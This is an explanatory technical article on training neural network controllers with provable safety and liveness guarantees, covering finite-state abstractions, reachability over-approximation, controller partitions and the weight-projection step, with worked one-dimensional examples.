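# Training neural network controllers with safety and liveness guarantees from finite-state abstractions

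## Neural controllers, reachable sets and what a safety proof covers

A neural network controller is a neural network that takes the state of a physical system, such as a car's position and speed, and outputs a control action, such as a steering angle. Engineers train these networks on recordings of an expert, or by trial and error with a numerical reward. Neither kind of training proves that the car will stay on the road. Formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs and machines, can provide such a proof. A common tool is the finite-state abstraction, a finite graph that represents the infinitely many states of the real system and that a computer can search completely. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) uses such a graph during training so that the finished network comes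 with a safety proof.

### The closed loop

Write x(t) for the state at step t and u(t) for the action. A model of the system is a function f with

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

A state-feedback controller is a function Ψ from states to actions, so u(t) = Ψ(x(t)). Substituting this into the system's dynamics gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), Ψ(x(t))), which describes the system and its controller together and is called the closed loop. Each state determines the action and therefore the next state, so the starting state alone determines the whole trajectory.

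Real vehicles move in continuous time. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022), the controller reads the state every δ seconds and holds its action constant until the next reading, while a differential equation governs the motion in between. Integrating that equation over δ gives the function f, so a proof about x(0), x(1), x(2), ... covers only the sampling instants. A car at 20 metres per second with δ = 0.1 travels 2 metres between readings, enough to pass through a barrier one metre thick without a single sampled state inside it. To cover the motion between readings as well, Tian and colleagues compute both the states reachable at the end of each interval and the states reachable at any moment during it.

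A one-dimensional system is enough to show most of the ideas. Let x be a number between 0 and 4, with

x(t+1) = 1.5 x(t) + u(t),

so that without control the state grows by half at every step. The forbidden set is [3, 4], the goal is [0, 1), and the system may start anywhere in [1, 3).

### ReLU networks as piecewise-affine functions

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(z, 0). A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces every negative entry with zero. A ReLU network chains such layers together, usually without the max in the last one. Here is a controller with two hidden units:

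N(x) = −max(x − 1, 0) − 0.5 max(x − 2, 0).

Below x = 1 both units output zero. Between 1 and 2 only the first is positive, and above 2 both are. On each stretch the network is a single function of the form Kx + b:

| States | Positive units | Action N(x) | K | b | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5x |
| 1 to 2 | first | 1 − x | −1 | 1 | 0.5x + 1 |
| 2 to 4 | both | 2 − 1.5x | −1.5 | 2 | 2 |

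Neighbouring formulas agree at x = 1 and at x = 2, so the function has kinks but no jumps.

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Once we fix which hidden units are positive, every max becomes either the identity or zero, so the network reduces to a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. The states that produce a given pattern of positive units are those that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so they form a polytope, and there are only finitely many patterns. Every ReLU network is therefore a continuous piecewise-affine (CPWA) function, meaning a continuous function that equals an affine map Kx + b on each of finitely many polytopes, called its linear regions.

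Conversely, by a theorem in *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), any piecewise linear function of n variables with a single output can be represented exactly by a ReLU network of depth at most ⌈log₂(n+1)⌉ + 1. The theorem gives no tight bound on the number of units needed. A method that covers all CPWA controllers therefore covers every ReLU network, without any computation on functions that no network could represent.

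### What rewards and test runs leave open

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network to maximise the cumulative reward over a run. A high average is compatible with disaster from a few starting states, and so is a long list of clean tests. Suppose training had left a narrow spike in the controller above, which takes only three more hidden units:

200 max(x − 1.24, 0) − 400 max(x − 1.25, 0) + 200 max(x − 1.26, 0).

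This adds nothing outside the interval from 1.24 to 1.26 and adds 2 to the action at its centre. From x = 1.25 the next state is now 1.625 + 2 = 3.625, which is inside the forbidden set. Only starting states within about 0.003 of 1.25 fail, or one in 320 if the start is uniformly random in [1, 3). A hundred random tests would all miss the fault about 73% of the time. More tests improve the odds of catching it, but the interval contains infinitely many states and each test checks only one, so a proof has to deal with whole sets of states at once.

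### Safety, liveness and reach-avoid

Sun and Shoukry state the proof's goal in terms of ξ(t), the state at step t of the trajectory from some initial state.

- Safety: for every t, ξ(t) lies outside every obstacle.
- Liveness: for some t between 1 and T, ξ(t) lies in the goal region.
- Reach-avoid: both of these hold.

A controller satisfies a specification on a set of starting states if the trajectory from every state in the set satisfies it. The safety clause has no time limit, which makes it stronger than the time-limited properties that many verification tools check. Safety is proved for the model f, so the theorem no longer applies to the car if its tyres grip less than they do in f.

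The two-unit controller without the spike is safe but not live. From x in [1, 2), the next state 0.5x + 1 lies in [1.5, 2). From [2, 3), the next state is exactly 2, and the system stays there. The system therefore reaches neither the forbidden set nor the goal from any start in [1, 3).

"Reach the goal within T steps" is strictly a safety property, not a liveness property, under the definitions in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). The paper treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has a continuation in P. "The system eventually reaches the goal" is a liveness property because any finite sequence of states can be followed by a goal state. A deadline rules this out. If T =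 10 and the states x(1) to x(10) all miss the goal, no continuation can satisfy the property. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) makes the same observation about real-time systems, where a response required within a time bound has many characteristics of safety.

Researchers working on neural controllers still call the bounded version liveness, but the distinction affects how to prove a property. Alpern and Schneider note that safety proofs rest on an invariance argument (the system never leaves some set), while liveness proofs need a well-foundedness argument, which typically means finding a quantity that cannot decrease forever. If the deadline is T steps, it is enough to follow the system for T steps.

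### Why exact reachability is out of reach

The reachable set after k steps, R(k), is the set of states that trajectories from allowed starting states can be in at step k. R(0) is the starting set, and R(k+1) is the image of R(k) under the closed loop. The system is safe exactly when no R(k) intersects the forbidden set. In the example, R(0) = [1, 3) and R(k) = [2 − 2⁻ᵏ, 2] for every k ≥ 1, so R(1) = [1.5, 2] and R(2) = [1.75, 2].

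A hybrid automaton couples a finite-state machine to continuously varying quantities, as a thermostat is coupled to the temperature of a room. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) gave an algorithm that decides reachability, meaning whether an automaton can reach a given state, for one restricted class. They also proved that no such algorithm exists for slight generalisations of that class. For finite automata with clocks, adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes reachability undecidable. The proof in the 1998 journal version uses two-counter machines, which are primitive computers with two whole-number registers. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts, and the automata can simulate these machines, so no algorithm can decide reachability for an arbitrary automaton either.

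Reachability is also undecidable for neural-network controllers, even when the plant only copies the action into the next state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this by simulating a program. The state holds the current program line and two counters, and a ReLU network with six hidden layers executes one instruction per step. The control loop reaches the line marked STOP exactly when the program halts, which is undecidable in general. For piecewise-affine maps, reachability is undecidable in two or more dimensions. *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* (2016) describes the one-dimensional case as open and lists bounded-time versions of reachability among the decidable problems.

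From a single starting state, one can compute the trajectory step by step and check each state against the forbidden set. The same method works from a polyhedral set of starting states if the plant, like a ReLU network, maps polyhedra to finite unions of polyhedra. If a collision is possible, the search will eventually find it, but finding none in a million steps does not rule out a collision at the next step.

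### Over-approximation

To prove safety, verification methods deliberately overestimate the set of states the system can reach. They compute a set R̄ that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set R. If R̄ does not overlap the forbidden set, neither does R, so the system is safe. If R̄ does overlap it, the test is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system can never reach.

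Interval arithmetic shows how the excess arises. Take x in [2, 3), where the two-unit controller outputs 2 − 1.5x. The term 1.5x lies between 3 and 4.5, and the action lies between −2.5 and −1. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between 0.5 and 3.5, which overlaps the forbidden set. The true next state is 2 for every x in the interval. The bounds are too wide because the calculation adds the ranges as if they were independent, although a larger x always comes with a more negative action. Splitting the interval at 2.5 and treating each half separately puts the next state between 1.25 and 2.75 in both cases, outside the forbidden set.

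Errors of this kind compound because the inflated set at one step is the input to the next. Tian and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with Polar, a tool that replaces the network with a polynomial plus an error interval. The error interval grew from ±0.98 at the third time step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

### Finite-state abstraction

Step-by-step over-approximation covers only finitely many steps, but the safety property covers all time. A finite-state abstraction avoids this limit by dividing the state space into finitely many cells and treating each cell as a node of a graph. For each cell, we over-approximate the set of states that the system can reach in one step from anywhere inside it, and draw an edge to every cell that this set intersects. The abstraction is sound if every real transition has a corresponding edge, so extra edges don't affect soundness.

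The safety proof is then a short induction. The initial state lies in some cell, and if x(t) lies in cell q, then x(t+1) lies in some cell to which q has an edge. Every real trajectory therefore follows a path in the graph. Because the graph is finite, a search can check whether any path leads from a starting cell to a forbidden cell. If none does, no trajectory ever enters the forbidden set, even though the system has infinitely many states and runs for unlimited time.

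The state space in the example can be divided into the cells [0, 1), [1, 2), [2, 3) and [3, 4]. The interval calculation gives [2, 3) edges to all four cells, but the edges to the goal cell [0, 1) and the forbidden cell [3, 4] are false. The false edge to the forbidden cell prevents a safety proof, and the one to the goal cell shows that an edge towards the goal is no evidence that the system will get there. If [2, 3) is cut in half, each half has edges only to itself, the other half and [1, 2). The cell [1, 2) maps into [1.5, 2), so its only edge is to itself. No path then leads to [3, 4], so the controller is safe. Finer grids need more cells, and the number grows quickly with dimension. A grid with 100 intervals per axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

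Control theorists developed this approach, known as symbolic control, well before anyone applied it to neural networks, and used it mostly to build controllers from scratch. For that purpose, the graph has one set of edges for each available action, and an algorithm picks an action in each cell so that every resulting edge is acceptable. Tabuada's textbook (2009), *Verification and Control of Hybrid Systems*, organises the field around bisimulation, a relation under which every transition in the graph has a matching one in the system and vice versa. It then introduces approximate versions that apply to more systems. Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal Logic Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, partition both the states and the inputs of a piecewise-affine system. They treat control as a game in which the controller picks the input and an adversary picks among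 the edges. They write specifications in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "always avoid A and eventually visit B". They call their own procedure "conservative and expensive". It is conservative partly because a self-loop in the graph can allow the system to stay in a cell forever, even though the real system must eventually leave.

A controller that wins on the graph must also work on the real system. The older condition, alternating simulation, permits the real input to differ from the one chosen on the graph. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) show that the real controller may then need the exact state, when sensors supply only a rounded one, and may have to include the whole abstraction, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions. Their feedback refinement relation is stricter.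 Every input available in a cell must be available at each real state in that cell, and applying it there must lead only to states whose cells are successors in the graph. If cells overlap, every cell containing the next state must be a successor. The controller then needs to know only which cell the system is in. Reissig and colleagues prove that the relation is both necessary and sufficient for connecting the controller to the real system in this simple way. They also let f return a set of possible next states, so that one proof can cover a range of disturbances.

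### Where a proof can enter

Sun and Shoukry classify work on safe learned controllers by when it deals with safety. Much of the research on safe training shapes the reward or adds constraints to the learning problem, which makes unsafe behaviour rarer but does not rule it out. Getting a proof during training requires restricting the network to a family of functions already known to be safe. Sun and Shoukry take this approach, and their graph replaces each single input with a set of affine feedback parameters (K, b), called a controller partition.

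Verification after training checks a finished network, so the designer can train it in any way. However, a failed proof may mean either that the controller is dangerous or that the over-approximation is too loose, and the verifier does not by itself produce a better network. At run time, a shield can replace or withhold unsafe actions while the controller operates. The shield then needs a proof instead of the network, and it must keep up with the system throughout operation. Sun and Shoukry object that many run-time methods require heavy computation, work only with particular controller structures or depend on special assumptions about the system model.

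## A finite model that covers every allowed network

A safety proof that comes before training has to hold for every network that training might produce. Sun and Shoukry therefore reason about feedback parameters instead of weights. A ReLU network of any size applies some affine law Kx + b at each state. If every permitted pair (K, b) is safe in a given cell of the state space, then every network that uses only those pairs in that cell is safe there too. They compute the safe pairs for each cell from the model f, the obstacles and limits on K and b, without using a network.

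### Dividing the states and the parameters

Sun and Shoukry first divide the state space into cells. The goal is one cell, each obstacle is one cell, and the rest of the space becomes a grid of boxes that touch only at their boundaries. They fix the box size in advance but note that refining the grid adaptively would also work.

With n state variables and m inputs, K has mn entries and b has m, so each pair (K, b) is a point in a space of m(n+1) dimensions. The designer chooses a bounded polytope of allowed pairs and divides it into finitely many smaller polytopes, called controller partitions. A CPWA function belongs to a partition P on a cell q if the pair (K, b) for every linear region that meets q lies in P.

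A nonlinear system in one dimension is enough to show the whole calculation. Writing x⁺ for the next state, let

x⁺ = x + 0.1x² + u.

The goal is [0, 1], the ordinary cells are q₁ = [1, 2] and q₂ = [2, 3], and everything above 3 is an obstacle. The controller is u = kx + b on each linear region, and the example allows only two controller partitions:

- P₁ has k between −0.5 and −0.4 and b between −0.2 and 0.
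- P₂ has k between −0.1 and 0 and b between 0.05 and 0.2.

Every law in P₁ lowers the state from anywhere in q₁ or q₂, and every law in P₂ raises it.

The network N(x) = −0.48x + 0.08 max(x − 2.5, 0) belongs to P₁ on both cells. Its slope k is −0.48 below 2.5 and −0.4 above, and b is 0 below and −0.2 above. Because b is the value that the affine piece would take at x = 0, a kink at 2.5 that raises the slope by s lowers b by 2.5s. Since b can vary by only 0.2 within P₁, the slope can change by at most 0.08 at that point, although the range of k alone would allow 0.1.

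### One step from a cell

The posterior of a cell q under a partition P is the set of states that the system can reach in one step from q with a law from P:

Post(q, P) = { f(x, Kx + b) : x in q, (K, b) in P }.

Substituting u = kx + b into the example gives x⁺ = (1 + k)x + 0.1x² + b. In q₁ and q₂ this rises with x, with k and with b, so the smallest next state comes from the three smallest values and the largest from the three largest. For q₂ and P₁ the extremes are

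- 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, and
- 0.6 × 3 + 0.9 + 0 = 2.7,

so Post(q₂, P₁) = [1.2, 2.7].

In higher dimensions the exact posterior of a nonlinear system is usually too hard to compute, so Sun and Shoukry replace it with an over-approximation, P̄ost. They compute it as a box, using the Matlab library that Meyer, Devonport and Arcak presented in *TIRA* (2019). Storing a box takes only two vectors, and comparing coordinates shows which cells it overlaps. The library's main methods extend the corner calculation above. If each coordinate of the next state always rises or always falls with each variable, its extremes lie at corners, and evaluating two corners per coordinate gives the tightest possible box. If the direction can change, the methods add a correction term that widens the box.

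The safety proof depends on P̄ost containing Post, and numerical approximations can break this containment. When a differential equation describes the plant, Meyer and colleagues compute its trajectories with Runge–Kutta methods and ignore the integration error. They also offer two ways to bound how strongly the next state depends on each variable. Interval arithmetic gives guaranteed bounds, but these tend to be very loose. Sampling followed by a search for counterexamples gives much tighter bounds with no formal guarantee.

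### The posterior graph

Let Next(q, P) be the set of cells that P̄ost(q, P) intersects. The posterior graph has an edge from q to each cell that is in Next(q, P) for at least one partition P, and the edge's label lists all such partitions. The goal and the obstacles have no outgoing edges because a run is considered over once the system reaches one of them. Each partition in a label stands for infinitely many controllers, whereas the graphs in the previous section described a single controller.

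| Cell | Partition | Next state | Cells it may enter | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | P₁ | 0.4 to 1.6 | goal, q₁ | yes |
| q₁ | P₂ | 1.05 to 2.6 | q₁, q₂ | yes |
| q₂ | P₁ | 1.2 to 2.7 | q₁, q₂ | yes |
| q₂ | P₂ | 2.25 to 4.1 | q₂, obstacle | no |

Checking for direct edges to the obstacle is not enough to fill in the last column. P₂ can drive the state from q₁ into q₂, but it is safe at q₁ because P₁ is available at q₂ to bring the state back down. If q₂ had no safe partition, P₂ would be unsafe at q₁.

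### Working backwards from the obstacles

To account for such dependencies, Sun and Shoukry start from the obstacles and work backwards. Let U₀ be the set of obstacle cells. At pass j, they add every cell from which each partition might lead into the set found so far:

Uⱼ = Uⱼ₋₁ ∪ { q : for every P, Next(q, P) intersects Uⱼ₋₁ }.

The calculation stops when a pass adds nothing. The set never shrinks and there are finitely many cells, so it always stops. The cells left outside the final set are the safe cells, and

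P_safe(q) = { P : every cell in Next(q, P) is safe }.

In the example, the first pass adds nothing, because P₁ keeps the system out of the obstacle from both q₁ and q₂. The result is P_safe(q₁) = {P₁, P₂} and P_safe(q₂) = {P₁}.

If P₂ were the only partition, the first pass would add q₂, which can lead to the obstacle, and the second would add q₁, which can lead to q₂. Both additions are correct because under any law in P₂ the state rises by at least 0.025 per step from anywhere in [0, 3], so every such controller eventually drives it above 3.

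The calculation can also reject safe cells. Suppose the designer merged the two partitions into one box, with k between −0.5 and 0 and b between −0.2 and 0.2. The next state from q₂ would then lie between 1.2 and 4.1, and from q₁ between 0.4 and 2.6. The first pass would remove q₂ and the second would remove q₁, although the box contains all the safe laws in P₁. A cell counts as safe only if some whole partition is safe there, so a coarse partition can be rejected because of its unsafe controllers even when it also contains safe ones.

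### Why the safe cells stay safe

The safe cells form a control-invariant set, meaning that every safe cell q has at least one partition P for which every cell in Next(q, P) is safe (Sun and Shoukry, Proposition 4). This holds because the last pass added nothing to the unsafe set. If some safe cell q had no such partition, Next(q, P) would contain an unsafe cell for every P, and the last pass would have added q.

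The safe set is also the largest one that this graph can support. If S is any set of non-obstacle cells in which each cell has a partition that keeps the system in S, the first pass can't remove a cell from S, because that partition leads only to cells of S, none of which is marked unsafe yet. The same holds for each later pass, so the safe set contains S. To find more safe states, the designer has to change the graph by using smaller cells, smaller partitions or tighter bounds on Post.

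Theorem 5 extends the result from cells to controllers. If the controller assigns each safe cell q a CPWA function whose parameters belong to a partition in P_safe(q), and uses that function whenever the state is in q, then no trajectory starting in a safe cell ever enters an obstacle.

The proof follows one step of the system:

1. The state x lies in a safe cell q, and the controller applies Kx + b for some (K, b) in a partition P from P_safe(q).
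2. The next state therefore lies in Post(q, P), and so in P̄ost(q, P).
3. Any cell that contains the next state intersects P̄ost(q, P), so it belongs to Next(q, P).
4. Every cell in Next(q, P) is safe, by the definition of P_safe.

The next state is therefore also in a safe cell, and the same argument applies at every later step. Proposition 4 ensures that P_safe(q) is never empty, so a suitable function always exists.

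The argument applies to one state at a time and uses only the affine law at that state, so it holds for any number of layers or linear regions. Regions within a cell may use laws from different safe partitions. The controller also doesn't have to be continuous across cell boundaries. With P₂ in q₁ and P₁ in q₂, the action at x = 2 jumps from a value between −0.15 and 0.2 to one between −1.2 and −0.8. A single continuous network can't make that jump, so Sun and Shoukry train a local network for each cell or group of cells and use fixed layers to select the active one. During training, they keep each local network in its partition by projecting its output weights.

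Step 3 assumes that the cells cover every state in P̄ost(q, P). This fails in the example at the goal cell, [0, 1], because P₁ leads from there to [−0.2, 0.7] and no cell contains the states below 0. Next(goal, P₁) therefore contains only the goal cell, so the formula for P_safe would accept P₁ there even though the system can leave the modelled space. A simple fix is to treat everything outside the state space as another obstacle. If the system must stay safe after it reaches the goal, it can use P₂, which leads from the goal cell to [0.05, 1.3], an interval covered by the goal cell and q₁.

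### Why the parameters and not the inputs

Symbolic control usually divides the input space, which has fewer dimensions than the space of feedback parameters. On q₂, the laws in P₁ produce inputs between −0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = −1.7 and −0.4 × 2 = −0.8. If the graph recorded only this range and allowed any input in it at any state in q₂, the next state could be as high as 3 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 3.1, which is inside the obstacle. No law in P₁ can cause this, because the input −0.8 occurs only at x = 2. At x = 3, the laws in P₁ produce inputs between −1.7 and −1.2, so the next state is at most 2.7.

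The safety proof for P₁ depends on this link between state and action, and treating the inputs as free ranges discards it. With the inputs of P₁ and P₂ treated this way, q₂ has no safe choice. This makes q₁ unsafe as well, because from q₁ the range for P₁ leads to [−0.1, 2], which touches q₂, and the range for P₂ leads well into q₂.

Input ranges can still prove some controllers safe. Any controller whose output on q₂ stays between −1.7 and −1 leads to a next state between 0.7 and 2.9, even if the controller isn't piecewise affine. The law u = −0.4x is also safe, since its next state from q₂ lies between 1.6 and 2.7, but it fails this test because its output at x = 2 is −0.8, outside that range.

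Most abstraction algorithms go further and assign a single constant input to each cell. According to *Dionysos.jl* (2024), which describes a software platform for symbolic control, most of them rely on the feedback refinement relation of Reissig and colleagues, under which the input depends only on the cell. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which builds controllers from requirements in ordinary language, still cites this relation as an example of a suitable link between the graph and the real system. Constant inputs work well when the sensor reports only the cell, but they suit a single ReLU network poorly. The network is continuous and neighbouring cells share boundary points, so if it is constant on every cell, it is constant everywhere.

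*Memoryless concretization relation* (Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which constant inputs fail. The system is x⁺ = x + u on the interval [−L, L], the goal is the single point 0, and the cells are the negative numbers, zero and the positive numbers. A constant input sends at most one state of the positive cell to zero, and the rest overshoot or fall short, so on the graph no choice of constant inputs is certain to reach the goal. The affine law u = −x reaches it in one step from every state.

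Their relation keeps the feedback refinement relation's condition on successors but lets the real input differ from the abstract one, so the input can vary within a cell. The controller still needs only the current state. Sun and Shoukry's graph satisfies this relation if the cells cover every posterior. In that graph, the abstract action is P, and the real input is Kx + b for any (K, b) in P.

Feedback can also shrink the posterior. Under a constant input, the possible next states from q₂ span an interval of length 1.5. With u = −1.5x + 2.1, they all lie between 1.475 and 1.5, well inside q₁. Egidio, Lima and Jungers (2022), in *State-feedback Abstractions for Optimal Control of Piecewise-affine Systems*, use such laws to build a graph. Each edge has one affine law that sends a whole cell into a single other cell despite bounded noise, so a shortest-path search can plan the route. They note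 that the usual method, which discretises the inputs and bounds how far nearby trajectories drift apart, gives looser graphs when trajectories diverge.

Sun and Shoukry keep a set of laws for each edge so that training can choose among them. Under the middle law of P₁, with k = −0.45 and b = −0.1, the next states from q₂ span an interval of length 1.05, compared with 1.5 for the full partition. Larger partitions give training more laws to choose from but are harder to prove safe.

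Dividing the parameters also takes a lot of computation. A system with three state variables and two inputs has eight feedback parameters. Splitting each parameter into ten intervals gives 100 million controller partitions, compared with 100 input ranges if each input is split into ten. The graph needs a separate over-approximation for each combination of cell and partition, so in practice the designer has to use coarse partitions or a narrow range of parameters.

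### What the proof assumes

The model f must be known, or its error must be bounded. If the real next state can differ from the model's by at most d, the proof still holds once every posterior is widened by d in each direction. Sun and Shoukry include such a bounded disturbance in the model of their small robot car. In the example, with runs ending at the goal, the safety table holds for any d below 0.3. At d = 0.35, Post(q₂, P₁) grows to [0.85, 3.05] and touches the obstacle, so q₂ becomes unsafe. P₂ is then no longer safe at q₁, because it can lead to q₂. P₁ remains safe there, since its widened posterior is [0.05, 1.95].

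When no firm bound on the model error is available, the guarantee must be weaker. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) estimates the error from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a normal distribution for the error at each state and action. It keeps the same division into cells and controller partitions but assigns probabilities to the edges, and the network meets its specification with at least a stated probability. A simulator can replace an explicit formula for the nominal dynamics.

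The parameters must also be bounded, because a finite number of bounded partitions cannot cover an unlimited range. The bounds exclude some safe controllers, but they also exclude faults like the narrow spike in the previous section, whose slopes of around 200 and −200 are far outside P₁ and P₂.

Finally, the proof covers only the sampling instants. If the system moves no faster than v and the controller reads the state every δ seconds, every point on the path is within vδ/2 of a sampled position. Enlarging the obstacles by that distance before building the graph therefore covers the motion in between. For the previous section's car, which travels 2 metres between readings, this adds 1 metre to each side of an obstacle. The larger obstacles leave less free space, so some cells may lose their last safe partition.

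## Keeping the network inside the safe family during training

By Theorem 5, a controller is safe if every affine law it applies in a safe cell belongs to a partition that is safe for that cell. Ordinary training does not enforce this condition, so Sun and Shoukry add a step called weight projection. It changes the trained network's output weights as little as possible, by a measure given below, so that all its laws lie in the chosen partition.

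### The training loop

Each safe cell q gets its own small ReLU network. Before training it, the designer picks one partition P from P_safe(q), the partitions that are safe in q. Each round of the loop then has four steps:

1. Train the network with ordinary imitation learning or reinforcement learning.
2. List the network's linear regions that meet q.
3. Compute new output weights for which the pair (K, b) on every listed region lies in P.
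4. Replace the old output weights with the new ones.

The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds and always ends with a projection, because a training step could push a law out of P.

Step 1 can use any learning algorithm, but the projection changes the network less if training already steers it towards P. For imitation learning, Sun and Shoukry require every training example (x, u) to satisfy u = Kx + b for some (K, b) in P. In the running example, x⁺ = x + 0.1x² + u, the cells are q₁ = [1, 2] and q₂ = [2, 3], and P₁ contains the laws kx + b with −0.5 ≤ k ≤ −0.4 and −0.2 ≤ b ≤ 0. An expert's action at x = 3 must therefore lie between −1.7 and −1.2.

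For reinforcement learning, they give a high reward to state-action pairs that meet the same condition. In their 2022 paper, Sun and Shoukry use the reward

r(x, u) = −α cost(x, u) − β ‖u − κ(x)‖,

where α and β are positive constants and κ is the law at the centre of P. For P₁, κ(x) = −0.45x − 0.1, so the second term pulls the actions towards the middle of the partition. In the 2021 experiments, Sun and Shoukry found that the projection usually changed the weights little, and in simulation they projected only once, after training had finished.

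### Why only the output layer changes

Let h(x) be the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer. The network is then

N(x) = W h(x) + c,

where W and c are the output weights and biases, and the output layer has no max. Whether a hidden unit is on at x depends only on the hidden weights. Changing W and c therefore leaves the boundaries between linear regions where they are and changes only the affine law on each region.

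On a given region, h(x) = Ax + a for a known matrix A and vector a. Substituting this into N gives

K = WA and b = Wa + c,

so K and b depend linearly on the output weights and biases. If the hidden weights could change too, K would contain products of unknown weights, and the regions would move during the calculation.

This argument depends on the definition of a linear region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six commonly used definitions that are not equivalent. Two are based on which hidden units are on, and four on the function the network computes. Under the function-based definitions, a new output layer can change the regions, because giving a hidden unit zero output weight can remove its kink and merge the regions on either side. The projection needs regions defined by the hidden units,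 because h must be affine on each region.

### Bounding the change in the actions

Ideally, the projection would minimise the largest change in the controller's action anywhere in the cell. Sun and Shoukry measure the change at a state by summing the absolute changes in the outputs.

If the output weights change by ΔW and the biases by Δc, output i changes by

Σⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ hⱼ(x) + Δcᵢ.

Hidden outputs are never negative, so the size of this change is at most

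Σⱼ |ΔWᵢⱼ| hⱼ(x) + |Δcᵢ|.

Let B(x) be the sum of these bounds over all outputs. On each linear region h is affine, so B is affine too, and an affine function on a polytope takes its largest value at a vertex. The change in the action anywhere in q is therefore at most the largest value of B at the vertices of the regions' intersections with q (Proposition 6), so only finitely many points need to be checked.

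Sun and Shoukry minimise this bound instead of the change itself. Proposition 7 shows that the resulting problem is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Write W′ and c′ for the new weights and biases, and introduce extra variables t, sᵢⱼ and vᵢ. The program minimises t subject to three groups of constraints:

- Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ hⱼ(x) + Σᵢ vᵢ ≤ t at every vertex x.
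- |W′ᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ| ≤ sᵢⱼ and |c′ᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ vᵢ.
- (W′A, W′a + c′) lies in P for every region that meets q, with that region's own A and a.

The values hⱼ(x) are known numbers at each vertex, so the first group is linear. Each absolute value in the second group splits into two linear inequalities. P is a polytope and the law on each region is linear in W′ and c′, so the third group is also a finite list of linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle such programs in time that grows polynomially with program size.

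### A projection worked by hand

Take the cell q₂ with partition P₁ and the network

N(x) = w₁ max(x, 0) + w₂ max(x − 2.5, 0) + c.

Suppose training ends with (w₁, w₂, c) = (−0.3, −0.3, −0.1). The kink at 2.5 divides the cell into two regions, and neither law is in P₁:

| Region | k | b | Trained (k, b) | Projected (k, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 | w₁ | c | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.4, −0.1) |
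| 2.5 to 3 | w₁ + w₂ | c − 2.5w₂ | (−0.6, 0.65) | (−0.44, 0) |

The vertices are 2, 2.5 and 3. Both hidden outputs are largest at x = 3, so the program minimises the bound there:

3|Δw₁| + 0.5|Δw₂| + |Δc|.

The slope on the left must fall to −0.4 or lower, so w₁ changes by 0.1, which adds 0.3 to the bound. On the right, b must not exceed 0, which requires w₂ ≥ 0.4c. If c stays at −0.1, w₂ must rise by 0.26 to −0.04, which adds 0.13. Lowering c would allow a smaller change in w₂, but each unit would add 1 to the bound and remove only 0.2. The solution is therefore (−0.4, −0.04, −0.1), with a bound of 0.43.

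The action actually changes by less:

| State | Trained action | Projected action | Change | B(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | −0.85 | −1.1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −1.15 | −1.32 | −0.17 | 0.43 |

At x = 3, the change in w₁ lowers the action by 0.3 and the change in w₂ raises it by 0.13. The bound adds the two amounts as if they had the same sign. The largest actual change in the action is 0.25, at the kink.

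Because of this, the smallest bound does not always give the smallest change. The law u = −0.4x also belongs to P₁, and the network produces it with the weights (−0.4, 0, 0). It changes the action by at most 0.15, but its bound is 0.55, so the program returns the other solution.

A linear program could also have minimised the true change directly. On each region, the change in each output is affine in x, and the absolute value of an affine function is largest at a vertex, so it is enough to limit the true change at the vertices. This takes one extra variable for each output at each vertex. In the example, this gives u = −0.4x.

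### What the projection guarantees, and when it fails

Theorem 8 states that, for a safe cell q and any partition P in P_safe(q), a network whose output weights come from the projection onto P is safe at q. The constraints ensure that every law the network applies in q lies in P, and safety then follows from Theorem 5. On its own, Theorem 8 covers only one step, from q into some safe cell, where another local network may take over. The corresponding theorem in Sun and Shoukry's 2022 paper states only that the network's laws on q belong to P.

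Belonging to P is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The unprojected network in the example was already safe on q₂. Its next states run from 1.7 to 2.75, all inside q₁ and q₂, although both of its laws are outside P₁. The projection still changed its next states, which now run from 1.5 to 2.58. Such changes cannot make the controller unsafe, but they can make it follow the expert less closely.

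Theorem 8 also presupposes that the linear program has a solution, and it may not. Consider a network with a single hidden unit,

N(x) = w max(x − 2.5, 0) + c.

Between 2 and 2.5 the unit is off, so the slope is zero whatever w and c are. P₁ requires a slope of −0.4 or lower, so no choice of output weights satisfies the constraints. If P excludes zero slope, the same happens in any network with a region in q where all the units in the last hidden layer are off.

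With several state variables, the program can fail even where some units are active. In a network with one hidden layer, each row of K is a weighted sum of the slopes of the active units. If a robot has three state variables and only two units are active in some region, the possible slopes form a plane in a three-dimensional space, and P may not intersect that plane. The published training loop has no step for this case. The designer would have to train again, add units or choose another safe partition.

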